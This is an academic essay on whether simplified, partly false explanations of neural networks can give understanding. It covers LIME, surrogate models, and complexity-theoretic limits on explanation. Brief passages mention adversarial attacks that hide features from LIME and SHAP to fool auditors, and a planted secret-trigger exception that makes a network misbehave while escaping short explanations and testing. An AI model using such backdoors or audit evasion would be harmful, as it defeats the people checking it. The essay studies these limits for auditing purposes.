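People can use an explanation of a large network only if it leaves out most of the weights, and many of the explanations researchers offer are also partly false. Being partly false need not make an explanation bad, because scientists have long explained gases, animal populations and cities with models they know to be false. But scientists often know why the false assumptions in those models do little harm, and it is not obvious that anyone knows this for explanations of trained networks.

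### The ideal gas and the segregated checkerboard

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its temperature T and the amount of gas n, with R a constant. To derive it, physicists treat molecules as points that take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Both assumptions are false, but they make the derivation easy. If molecules never get in each other's way, doubling the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the room each one has, and the pressure halves.

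In a thin gas these falsehoods matter little, because the molecules are mostly too far apart to affect one another. Physicists can calculate how little by adding correction terms:

PV/nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

Here v is the volume per unit amount of gas, B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, and C corrects for interactions among three. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, B/v is about −0.005, so the ideal gas law overstates the pressure by about 0.5%. At a tenth of the volume, the error is about 5%. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that the simple law is worth keeping even though physicists can correct it, because it makes clear that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas. At high pressures, where interactions do matter, physicists use other equations.

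Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a nitrogen pollution model from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travels no more than 5 km, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. They later removed the limit because it put too much blame on farms. People wanted to know who was polluting, and the road nitrogen that travelled beyond 5 km was not negligible for that question.

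Some models succeed even though they leave out things that matter a great deal. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is a *toy model*, an extremely simple and highly idealised model of something real. Members of two groups live on a checkerboard, and each person moves to an empty square if too few neighbours belong to the same group. Even a weak preference for neighbours of the same group leaves the board segregated. Sullivan points out in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that in this model moving costs nothing, anyone can move to any empty square, there is no institutional racism, and people care about only one thing.

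Nobody can say how large an error these assumptions cause in a real city, so researchers conclude from the model only that a city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, because it shows how segregation could come about without showing why any actual city is segregated.

Physicists can make precise claims with the ideal gas law because they know which factors are negligible and how large the error is. Without that knowledge, users of Schelling's model can claim only that their explanation is possible. A rejected loan applicant needs more than that, since she could have guessed that the model may have refused her because of her debts. Researchers can also check both the simple model and any more detailed one against the same gas or the same city.

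### When the target is another model

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, asks whether simple surrogates work like scientific toy models. In one of his examples, Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to sort patients into high and low risk of type 2 diabetes from their prescriptions, diagnosis codes and demographic details. They then extracted a surrogate, a single decision tree that imitates the forest with a short series of yes-or-no questions. The tree performed better than other simple methods but worse than the forest.

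A toy model of a gas and a detailed one both describe the gas, whereas the tree describes another model, the forest. The forest's developers wanted accurate predictions, so they let it use any helpful correlation, whether or not it reflected a cause of diabetes. Páez argues that none of the usual philosophical accounts of models fits this case.

In what philosophers call Galilean idealisation, physicists accept a falsehood only until better mathematics or faster computers let them remove it. Páez says that the tree is not a Galilean idealisation, because correcting it completely would turn it into the forest. Other idealisations are permanent. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that a good idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that don't. Páez calls this Aristotelian idealisation, and Sullivan calls it minimalist. Páez thinks that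 surrogates cannot meet Strevens's standard, because many different surrogates fit about equally well, whereas a factor either makes a difference or doesn't. He says there is no "ground truth" that surrogates must match.

But a surrogate can be checked against the outputs of the original model. Páez takes the point about many equally good models from researchers who built a list of rules for predicting strokes from patient data. They were discussing rival ways of making that prediction, and their rules did not imitate another model. Suppose instead that two surrogates for the wind network give the forecast as x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Their average errors are equal for evenly spread readings, but they disagree about whether raising the first reading raises or lowers the forecast. For any particular readings, we can find out which is right by running the network twice, with the first reading raised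 the second time.

Philosophers have also held that a model represents its target through isomorphism (an exact match of structure), similarity or analogy. Páez rejects isomorphism and structural similarity because a surrogate may be a different type of algorithm from its target and may use different features. He also rules out analogy but gives no separate argument. On his pragmatic account, a surrogate represents a model because someone uses it that way for a purpose, and it is good if it helps that person predict and influence what the model does. How simple it should be depends on whether the user is a patient, a doctor, a developer or an auditor.

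This account still requires a kind of similarity. Páez says a surrogate must approximate the original model's performance "to a reasonable degree", so the two must give similar outputs for similar inputs. Their inner workings are not similar, but he says surrogates are not meant to reveal how the original works inside.

In the patient's case, the tree is a model of the forest, so it can describe the forest well and still be a poor guide to diabetes. According to Páez, she could learn from the tree that lowering her cholesterol and using less tobacco would improve her classification, whereas she can do nothing about her age. But a change that improves her classification need not improve her health. The forest also uses prescriptions, so she might get a lower score by not collecting a medicine she needs. Páez accepts that surrogates do not supply the missing causal information.

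### Can a false explanation give understanding?

Rudin claims that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" and, as Sullivan reports, wants people to stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Páez describes a different kind of evidence that supports her advice. Jung and colleagues developed a checklist for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only a defendant's age and any earlier failure to appear in court, but on a dataset of 165,000 cases it did as well as random forests trained on 64 features. If a checklist works as well as a random forest, judges don't need the forest or an explanation of it. This is a reason to prefer simple models where they perform well, but it doesn't show that false explanations of opaque models are useless where simple models perform poorly.

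Will Fleisher, whose argument Sullivan takes up, grants that the explanations are false but denies that this prevents understanding. His main example is LIME, which varies an input and fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of features, to the model's outputs. The fit gives the most importance to variations close to the original input, and the weights indicate how much each feature mattered.

Fleisher compares LIME with scientific idealisation in three ways. LIME's weighted sum is simple enough for people to grasp. It marks minor features as unimportant by setting their weights to zero, as physicists set the forces between gas molecules to zero. It also isolates one pattern by leaving out other real patterns. Biologists do the same when they explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. They assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes it easier to see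 how bats gain from returning favours.

Developers have also learned true things about their models from LIME. In one case, LIME's results indicated that a classifier was relying on the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

However, physicists know that they can ignore the forces between gas molecules because they have calculated the effect of including them. LIME's zeros come instead from fitting a formula to a sample, and someone who sees only the result cannot tell a harmless zero from a misleading one. Fleisher answers that we also understand bats and climates only through imperfect models, which we judge by how well they predict and explain. He wants researchers to judge explanations of networks in the same way, and admits that many current ones may fail. His argument therefore shows that false explanations can be good, but leaves open which ones are.

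An explanation of a network is easier to check than an explanation of blood-sharing in bats. Nobody can rerun the evolution of blood-sharing, but anyone with access to a network can run it on as many variations of an input as their computing resources allow.

### Testing LIME

Sullivan thinks Fleisher has shown only that methods like LIME aim at minimalist idealisation, and she proposes a way to check whether they achieve it. Her framework is called SIDEs, short for "separating idealisations from deceptive explanations". Its users examine, in stages, an explanation's purpose, the kind of idealisation involved, the standards and tests for that kind, and how the result is presented. An explanation fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages do not fit together.

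We can apply this to LIME's account of a refused loan, starting with its purpose. LIME's developers wanted to help people decide whether to trust a model, but trust can mean different things. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while a loan officer may trust only decisions whose reasons she understands. Another purpose would be to advise the applicant. If the applicant's gender made the biggest difference to the decision, useful advice would leave it out, because she cannot act on it, and so would hide the model's bias. We therefore have to choose a purpose, and we can suppose that the loan officer wants to know which features led to the refusal.

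Sullivan adopts Strevens's minimalist account of idealisation as a working hypothesis. It suits the loan officer, who wants to know what made a difference to the refusal. On this account, LIME may distort only the factors that made no difference.

Next we need a test. Sullivan considers a rule called *map*, which requires the explanation's model e to give the same output as the original model b for every input x:

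e(x) = b(x)

LIME fails this test. Sullivan cites a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. Even if LIME passed, that would not be enough for the loan officer, because two models can refuse the same applicants for different reasons.

A rule called *elimination* deals with this problem. It says that if an explanation treats some features as irrelevant, removing any combination Y of them from the full set of features X must leave the decision unchanged:

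b(X − Y) = b(X)

For the wolf classifier, this would mean painting over the animal and checking that the label stayed the same. Sullivan also considers relaxing either rule so that it only has to hold with a high enough probability. That may suit developers looking for bugs, but people affected by a decision may want the actual reason for it, not the most probable one.

The wind network shows how LIME can fail the elimination test. Suppose both readings are 5, so the forecast is 0, and LIME varies them evenly in both directions. Raising the first reading increases the forecast by as much as lowering it does, so the best-fitting weighted sum gives both readings weights close to zero. This is misleading, because replacing either reading with 6 changes the forecast to 1. For readings of 3 and 1 with small variations, by contrast, LIME would find weights of 1 and −1, which are exactly right.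 LIME can warn users when its formula fits the samples badly, as it would at 5 and 5, but the warning does not identify which features matter.

The elimination rule needs repairs before anyone can rely on it. An explanation that lists every feature as relevant passes automatically, because there is nothing to remove. Strevens asks for the smallest set of factors that still entails the outcome, and the formula omits that requirement. It is also unclear what removing a feature means, since most models need a value for every input. Replacing the applicant's income with the average may give a different result than replacing it with zero. Checking every combination of features also soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

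In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured the elimination rule. She infers from work by Slack and colleagues that LIME does not reliably satisfy it. They deliberately hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, another method that scores features. Their result is good evidence that a dishonest developer could fool an auditor, but weaker evidence about ordinary models, because most developers do not try to hide features in this way.

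Physicists who use the ideal gas law know roughly where it fails, but a loan officer who sees a bar chart of important features may not know that it comes from a formula that holds only for similar applications, if at all. Sullivan counts an explanation that misleads its users in this way as a failure, even if it has passed every mathematical test.

She concludes that the leading methods run a considerable risk of failing. As one remedy, she suggests combining several of them, as chemists use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions. Attacks that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a rule for combining explanations that conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse people. Agreement between methods may not prove much either, because LIME and SHAP both vary the inputs and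 so can make the same mistakes.

### Leaving things out without saying anything false

Abstraction avoids much of this trouble. The idealised formula for the wind network, x₁ − x₂, becomes true if we add "whenever the first reading is at least as high", because the statement then no longer covers the other cases. Rudin's argument does not apply to such statements, because an explanation can be true of a model without reproducing everything the model does.

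People could report LIME's results in the same way. The statement "For applicants with incomes and debts close to yours, larger debts make refusal more likely" can be true whatever the model does with employment history. A chart that shows employment history with a weight of zero also implies that it has no effect, which may be false.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for approximate explanations on similar grounds. Oh asks for "bounded factivity", meaning truth within explicitly stated limits. This standard is sensible, but Oh applies it only to methods that already capture meaningful patterns, and excludes those that do no better than chance. Finding the limits is difficult. Physicists can state the limits of the gas law in terms of pressure and temperature because they know how the error depends on them. For a large network, researchers have to discover where a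 simple statement stops being true, and the boundary may be too irregular to describe briefly.

Some philosophers define the terms differently. Sullivan follows Arnon Levy, who defines abstraction as a relation between two representations and idealisation as a relation between a model and the world, so the same model can be both an abstraction and an idealisation. On either definition, we cannot tell just from a decision tree being much shorter than a forest whether the tree has merely left things out or has got them wrong.

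### Do the parts of a network stand for anything?

When physicists simplify a model of the Earth and the Moon, they know what each symbol stands for, such as a mass or the strength of gravity. Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call such models *elementwise representational*. They argue that a neural network, by contrast, represents the phenomenon only as a whole.

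They illustrate the difference with data on students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 20. Their simplest model predicts a student's maths grade from the grade in Portuguese:

maths = 0.80 + 0.77 × Portuguese

The number 0.77 means that students who score one point higher in Portuguese score, on average, 0.77 points higher in maths. The model's mean squared error is 16.0, or a typical error of 4 points. A three-layer network that also uses 30 other facts about each student, such as age and parents' education, has a mean squared error of 8.9, or a typical error of about 3 points. Some of the gain comes from the extra information, since a linear model with multiple inputs reaches 12.4. But no weight in the network has a clear meaning like that of 0.77, because each weight's effect depends on the others.

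Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that units in a network stand for concepts we have not yet recognised. They show that a single unit in an image classifier can respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also cite experiments in which changing a unit generally did not affect the output in the way that changing the supposed concept should. Some training techniques also discourage units from specialising. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on any single one. Freiesleben and colleagues call the study of single elements "a hopeless enterprise" for anyone who wants to learn about the world from them.

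Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, defends a more cautious position. The input and output layers represent things, such as a person's height in centimetres, but Duede argues that the evidence gives us no good reason to believe that the hidden units and weights represent individual aspects of the target. He discusses a network that predicts the energy needed to form a material. Its developers saw that the first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they needed to show that these patterns stand for facts about materials, and instead assumed it.

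He is right that a pattern that looks like chemistry is not enough. But the developers could test their interpretation by changing the pattern inside the network and checking whether the predictions change as we would expect from chemistry. His argument concerns the evidence so far, so better evidence could overturn it.

If these authors are right, nobody can read the laws of chemistry from a network's weights, and we learn nothing new about cats from a unit that responds to them. It would also be a mistake to simplify a network by looking for individual units to ignore, because a unit that does little for one input may be essential for another. This objection does not cover combinations of units, such as 0.5A − 2B in the wind network. Freiesleben and colleagues limit their claim to learning about the world, and accept that an auditor who wants to know how the model itself works may have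 good reason to study single elements.

Their own method treats the network as a whole. The ideal model for minimising squared error, m, would give the average maths grade of all students who share the features X. If we average its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade Xₚ, we get the average maths grade Y for that Portuguese grade:

E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ]

The result contains error because a real network only approximates m and because the data are finite. Freiesleben and colleagues propose estimating both errors. Their results suggest that maths grades vary with Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17, although few students scored below 8. This association doesn't show whether better teaching of Portuguese would improve students' maths. But the result is a simple statement about the world with an estimate of its error, obtained without interpreting any of the network's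 weights.

### Knowing where a simplification fails

Duede classes trained networks as highly idealised models and compares them with a *lattice gas automaton*, a grid of points on which particles move in fixed steps. Physicists have used it to model fluid flow. Hardly any part of the grid resembles a real fluid, but some philosophers say it explains flow because the grid and the fluid belong to a class of systems that behave alike on a large scale, whatever their details. This gives physicists a reason to ignore the fluid's details. For a typical trained network, nobody has a comparable reason to ignore particular details.

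We can still tell what someone looks like from a photograph with inverted colours if we know how to convert the colours back. Sullivan argues that a network can likewise represent its target without resembling it, as long as we have a rule for translating facts about the network into facts about the target. But she admits that we may not know the rule.

In both cases we lack knowledge, but the arguments of Páez, Duede, and Freiesleben and colleagues do not show that nobody could ever acquire it. We already have it for the wind network. For large networks, we know from an agreement rate of 85% how often a surrogate fails, but not where. We can check a gas's pressure gauge to see whether the idealisation holds, but we cannot even assume that a surrogate which works for one input to a network will work for a very similar one. As Duede notes, changes to an image that are too small for people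 to see can make a classifier confidently give the wrong label.

For some models, the search for negligible factors would fail however much we knew, because there are none. One example is a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs that outputs "yes" if an odd number of them are "yes" and "no" otherwise. Changing any one input always changes the output, so a surrogate that ignores even one input will be wrong in exactly half of all possible cases, which is no better than tossing a coin. No idealisation that drops an input can work for this network. Yet the network can be explained briefly and with complete accuracy by saying that it checks whether the number of yeses is odd.

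## Mathematical proofs: how short, how accurate and how findable can an explanation be?

We can explain the odd-number network in one sentence because the function it computes has a short description. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each developed the idea of measuring an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Computer scientists call this length the object's Kolmogorov complexity. The characters 01 repeated a million times would fill a very thick book, but one line of code can print them. If someone filled the same book by tossing a coin for each character, almost certainly no program much shorter than the book could print the result.

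In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies this measure to trained models. The complexity of a model's function is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the model's output for every possible input. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language will run in another if we attach an interpreter, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program.

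### Most functions have no short description

A function that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible input settings. If it can return either "yes" or "no" for each setting, there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. There are fewer than 2^10,001 descriptions of up to 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters, or half a page of text), and each describes at most one function. Fewer than one function in 2^1,038,575 can therefore have a description this short.

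Allowing some errors does not help much. If we create a function by tossing a coin for each of the million settings, any given description will match it on about half of them. Rao uses a standard inequality to bound the chance that a description matches on at least three quarters, and here the bound is less than one in 2^189,000. Even with 2^10,001 descriptions, the chance that any of them does this well is negligible. Nearly every function of 20 inputs therefore differs from every half-page description on more than a quarter of the settings.

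Rao's claim that this holds even for descriptions almost as long as the complete table of outputs is wrong. A program could store the correct answers for the first 60% of the settings and, for all the others, give whichever answer is more common among them. It would be wrong on at most 20% of the settings and would need only about 630,000 bits instead of a million. For 20 inputs, Rao's proof works for descriptions of up to about 189,000 bits, or 24,000 characters, which is the length of a long magazine article.

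Trained models are not random choices from all possible functions. A random function of 100 yes-or-no inputs would take about 10³⁰ bits to describe, whereas a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The weights and a short program that runs the network completely describe what the model does, so its complexity cannot be much greater than the size of the weights file.

It can be far smaller. For 20 inputs, the odd-number function (mathematicians call it parity) has a description of 17 characters in the programming language Python:

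return sum(x) % 2

We can also build a network that computes parity. It has 20 hidden units, and each one adds up all the inputs. The first unit subtracts 0 from the sum, the second subtracts 1, and so on up to 19, and each unit turns a negative result into zero. If the weights from these units to the output are 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on, the output is 1 for an odd number of yeses and 0 for an even number. This network has 440 weights and biases. A trained network that computed parity might have a million untidy ones, but its function would be just as simple. We therefore cannot infer from a model's size that its behaviour has no short description.

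People need explanations to be short, but a short description may not be much use as an explanation. Rao takes a function's Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand it. But Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long a program must run. Suppose a network learns a board game by playing against itself, with its random choices generated from a fixed starting number. The rules of the game, the learning procedure and the starting number determine every weight in the trained network, and they might fit on a few pages. The network's complexity would then be at most a few pages. Yet someone who had read those pages would have no idea why the network sacrificed a piece, because they would have to carry out the entire training to find out.

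### Simpler explanations must be wrong somewhere

Rao's central theorem is that any explanation simpler than the model describes a function that differs from the model's function on at least one input. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, so the theorem applies when K(g) < K(f), where f is the model's function and g is the function that the explanation describes. If f and g agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g).

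In the theorem, "simpler" means simpler than the shortest possible description of what the model does, which may be much shorter than the list of weights. The theorem does not rule out the exact formula for the wind network, |x₁ − x₂|, because the formula and the network compute the same function and so have the same complexity. It therefore does not prove Rudin's claim that explanations of opaque models must be wrong.

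It is also hard to know when the theorem applies, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. We can show that a function has a short description by writing one down, but to show that it has none, we would have to rule out every short program, including those that run for centuries before they print anything. Someone who offers a half-page explanation of a large network usually cannot tell whether the explanation is too short to avoid errors.

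Even when errors are unavoidable, they may be extremely rare. Suppose a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs computes parity, except that it gives the wrong answer for one arbitrary setting. A complete description has to identify that setting, which takes about 100 bits. An explanation that omits the setting is simpler than the network and wrong for one setting in 10³⁰. For most purposes this error would not matter, but it would if someone had planted the exception as a secret signal that makes the network misbehave.

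Rao extends the theorem from the worst error to the average error over the inputs that a model receives in practice. Rao claims that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero. This is true if every possible input sometimes occurs, but it can fail if some never do.

For example, suppose a form has 20 yes-or-no boxes, and the last ten always repeat the first ten. Only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers occur. Suppose the network returns the answer in the first box for these, while its outputs for the other 1,047,552 are as irregular as coin tosses. The full function takes about a million bits to describe. But "it returns the answer in the first box" is correct for every submitted form, so this explanation's average error is zero.

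Rao replaces the model with a simpler function that agrees with it on the inputs that occur, then argues that this function plus corrections for the remaining inputs would describe the model. Rao says this description would be shorter than the model's shortest description, which is a contradiction. But the corrections can take a million bits, as they would for the form, so there is no contradiction.

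This gap in the proof matters for real models because most possible arrangements of pixels look like static that no camera will ever produce. A short explanation of an image classifier may be right about every photograph even if the classifier's response to static has no short description. Oh's proposal to state the limits within which an explanation is true would fit this case. The limits would have to exclude images altered to fool the classifier, since people do make these when they have a reason to.

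Rao also argues that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and the output never changes by more than the distance the inputs move. We can divide the possible inputs into small cells and list the model's output at the centre of each one. To keep the error within 0.1, Rao's method needs 64 cells for two inputs and about a trillion for ten. But this only shows that a table of that size is enough, not that an explanation has to be that long. The average of ten inputs also changes this slowly, and one line describes it exactly. Rao offers another theorem to show that long explanations are unavoidable for all such functions, but the average is a counterexample to that theorem too. Some functions of ten inputs do need enormous tables, but we cannot tell from the number of inputs alone whether a trained model computes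 one of them.

Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This is correct if "unrestricted" includes models whose behaviour is as irregular as a random function's. But it may still be possible to meet a regulator's demand for an accurate explanation of a particular model.

### Good performance in a complicated world

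A model might have a short description because it performs badly, like a language model that answers every question with "I don't know". Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, therefore include the model's performance and the difficulty of its task in their mathematics. They argue that four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the model does it well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Other researchers have proved limits for feature attribution, which gives each input a score, but Suzuki and Wang's result covers explanations of any form.

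By their strict standard, an explanation is completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They measure performance by log-loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct output. The loss is 1 bit if that probability is ½ and 3 bits if it is ⅛. They measure the complexity of the task by the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input.

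The proof uses the fact that a good predictor can compress data. For example, if a model gives four possible words the probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, we can divide the line from 0 to 1 into four segments with those lengths, one for each word. The third word gets the segment from ¾ to ⅞. In binary, every number in that segment starts with 0.110, so the three bits 110 are enough to identify the word. In general, we need about as many bits to identify an output as the model's log-loss for it, plus a few more for rounding.

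Now imagine that someone has the input x, a completely faithful explanation e of how the model responds to x, and these few bits for the correct output y. They can calculate the probabilities from the explanation, draw the line and read off the output. The explanation and the bits therefore work together as a program that produces y from x, and this program cannot be shorter than the shortest one. If Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y, |e| the length of the explanation in bits, and C(y|x) the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, then

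−log₂ Q(y|x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c

The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the other bits begin. The constant c covers the fixed decoding programs and is the same for every model, input and output. The inequality also holds if we replace each term with its expected value over the inputs and outputs that occur.

Suppose the right answer to a question has a complexity of 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation of a mediocre model with a log-loss of 1,500 bits for this answer must be at least about 480 bits long. For a better model with a log-loss of 200 bits, the explanation must be at least about 1,780 bits long. So for a complex task, better performance does require longer explanations.

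But these explanations, at between 1,000 and 2,000 bits, are only a couple of sentences long. A program can always produce an output by printing it, so an output's complexity cannot exceed its length by more than a constant. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation of a single response to be much longer than the response. The mammogram network chooses among four categories, so its output is 2 bits long and the inequality requires practically nothing. For a chatbot's reply of 500 words, the inequality might require an explanation of about 500 words, which anyone who could read the reply could also read.

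Suzuki and Wang have much longer explanations in mind, such as the full list of a language model's weights, which nobody could read. But their inequality does not imply that a faithful explanation of one response must be nearly as long as the weights, unless the response is that long too.

Randomness does not make explanations longer either. If we ask a model for 1,000 coin tosses, the right output is about 1,000 bits long and has no shorter description. The best possible model gives every sequence the same probability, so its log-loss is also 1,000 bits, yet "it imitates a fair coin" is a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge the general point. If they had measured the task by its *entropy*, the lowest average log-loss any model could achieve, the inequality would not constrain the length of explanations.

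An explanation therefore has to be long only when the right output is predictable but has no short description. In their example, the environment always produces the same long, patternless string. A model that has memorised the string has zero log-loss, and a complete explanation of its behaviour has to contain the string, which may make the explanation tedious but not hard to understand.

Suzuki and Wang's inequality has more serious consequences for global explanations. They point out that a global explanation must be at least as long as any local one, but we can get a stronger bound by treating a million questions as one input and their million answers as one output. Suppose a model has memorised a million ten-digit phone numbers that follow no pattern. Each number takes about 33 bits, so a completely faithful global explanation needs at least 33 million bits, and no future method can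 make it shorter. Reading it would take about three days without stopping at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. Language models have learned many such facts, including names, dates and irregular spellings, and a complete explanation must include them all.

Yet people understand how a phone book works without having read it. "The model looks up the name in a stored list and returns the number next to it" is an abstraction that omits the list. Suzuki and Wang count it as unfaithful, because nobody could work out the model's outputs from it, and they advise governments to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. The advice is sensible, but their proof only limits how much of a model's behaviour a short explanation can cover, so the explanation may still be accurate about the part it covers.

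They also show why the complexity of a complete description can be a poor guide to how well a simple one would do. Moving a tiny amount of probability in a simple distribution to an output that takes a million bits to name makes the distribution extremely complex, because a full description has to name that output. But someone who ignored the change would predict almost as well. Nearly all the complexity of the parity network with one exception likewise comes from that exception, which hardly ever occurs.

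Nobody can calculate the complexity term, so whether real tasks are complex in the required sense is an open question. Suzuki and Wang hypothesise, based on history, that if a short program could write good text, someone would probably have found one before large language models arrived. They leave partly faithful explanations and limits on a program's running time to later work.

### How hard is it to find the reason for an output?

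A short explanation is useless if nobody can find it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's individual outputs. They define a *sufficient reason* as a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. In their example, a journal uses a model to accept or reject papers. If the model rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, those two features are a sufficient reason for rejecting a paper that has both. Sufficient reasons that mention fewer inputs are more informative.

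For some models, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 4 points for a steady job, 3 for savings and 1 for being an existing customer, subtracts 3 for debts, and approves anyone who scores at least 3. One applicant has a job, savings, an account with the bank and no debts, so she scores 8. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we start with the lowest possible score, −3, and add back the facts about her that help the most until the score reaches at least 3. Her job raises it to 1 and her savings raise it to 4. The model approved her because she has a job and savings, and it would have done so even if she had debts and had never used the bank. "She has a job and no debts" is an equally short reason, so a decision may have more than one smallest sufficient reason.

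This kind of model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, is called a perceptron. The method works because each input affects the total separately, so we can rank the inputs' effects. We can't do this in a network with hidden layers. Barceló and colleagues compare perceptrons and multilayer networks with decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that separate branches can merge.

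Questions about a model can be classified by how quickly the computation needed to answer them grows with the model's size. A problem is *polynomial* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and computer scientists usually regard such problems as manageable. For an *NP-complete* problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most experts believe that none exists. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is "no", but there may be no quick way to confirm a "yes". *#P-complete* problems ask for the number of solutions, which experts believe is harder still.

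| Question about one output | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
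| If some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the others give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem involves two searches, one inside the other. We have already seen how long it can take to check by brute force whether three inputs out of 100 guarantee an output. To find three that do, we might have to repeat that check for all 161,700 sets of three. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports a similar pattern for finding how much of the input could change without altering the output. In the loan example, the bank would have approved the applicant even if she had been a new customer with no savings. Finding such statements is easy for perceptrons and decision diagrams but NP-complete for multilayer networks.

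These results fit the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. They do not settle whether trees are easier to interpret than linear models, because that depends on which question is asked about the model. With a finer mathematical analysis, Barceló and colleagues also find some evidence that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. They do not claim that the amount of computation is the right measure of interpretability. A decision diagram with a billion branches would do well by this measure, although nobody could understand it as a whole.

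We can see where the difficulty comes from by building a network that checks the solution to a logic puzzle. The puzzle asks for values of many yes-or-no variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a hidden unit that computes

max(0, c − a − b)

outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 otherwise. We add one such unit for each condition, and let the network answer "yes" only if all the units output 0. The network then says "yes" exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Anyone who could quickly tell whether its answer is "no" for every possible input could also tell whether the puzzle has a solution, and this is the best-known NP-complete problem. If there were a method that quickly answered such questions about all networks, it would quickly solve all these puzzles.

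### Circuits inside a network

Many researchers want to know which parts of a network produce its output, as well as which inputs matter. They look for a *circuit*, a small subset of the units and connections that can do a task without the rest. A network with only 100 hidden units has about 10³⁰ subsets of units, so nobody can try them all. In 2025, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham published an analysis of the computational complexity of this search. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) both cite it.

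One difficulty follows from Barceló and colleagues' results. Suppose someone claims that a circuit matches the whole network on every possible input, and take the simplest case, where the circuit always answers "no". To confirm the claim, we have to show that the whole network always answers "no", which is as hard as finding out whether a logic puzzle has no solution. So for some networks, even checking a circuit is difficult, and finding the smallest one can hardly be easier.

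Researchers usually settle for checking whether a circuit matches the network on a list of test inputs, which is quick because they only have to run both. This doesn't guarantee that the two match on other inputs. For some small networks, researchers have used circuits to prove how well the network performs over all its inputs.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A proof that a problem is intractable in this sense shows that no method is fast for every network, assuming the standard beliefs about NP-complete problems are true. Some method might still be fast for most networks, or for the ones that people actually train. We built the puzzle network by hand so that a question about it would be as hard as the puzzle, and gradient descent on photographs or loan records may never produce anything similar. Even the logic puzzles are often manageable. Chip designers routinely solve ones with many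 thousands of variables, because the puzzles in their work have a structure that programs can exploit.

A good global explanation of what a network computes, where we have one, can also save us a hard search for local explanations. If we know that a network computes parity, we know that the smallest sufficient reason for any output is the complete list of inputs, because changing any one of them would change the output. Someone who didn't know that the network computes parity and checked sets of inputs one by one might never finish.

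We can also accept a slightly weaker answer. If a decision tree reaches its output after eight questions, the answers to those questions are a sufficient reason with at most eight inputs. There may be a shorter one that is hard to find, but few people would need it. For a neural network, we can fix the inputs that we think matter and try random values for the others. If the output stays the same in 3,000 random trials, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 settings of those other inputs would change it. This is enough for the relaxed version of Sullivan's elimination rule, but not to find a planted exception that affects one setting in 10³⁰.

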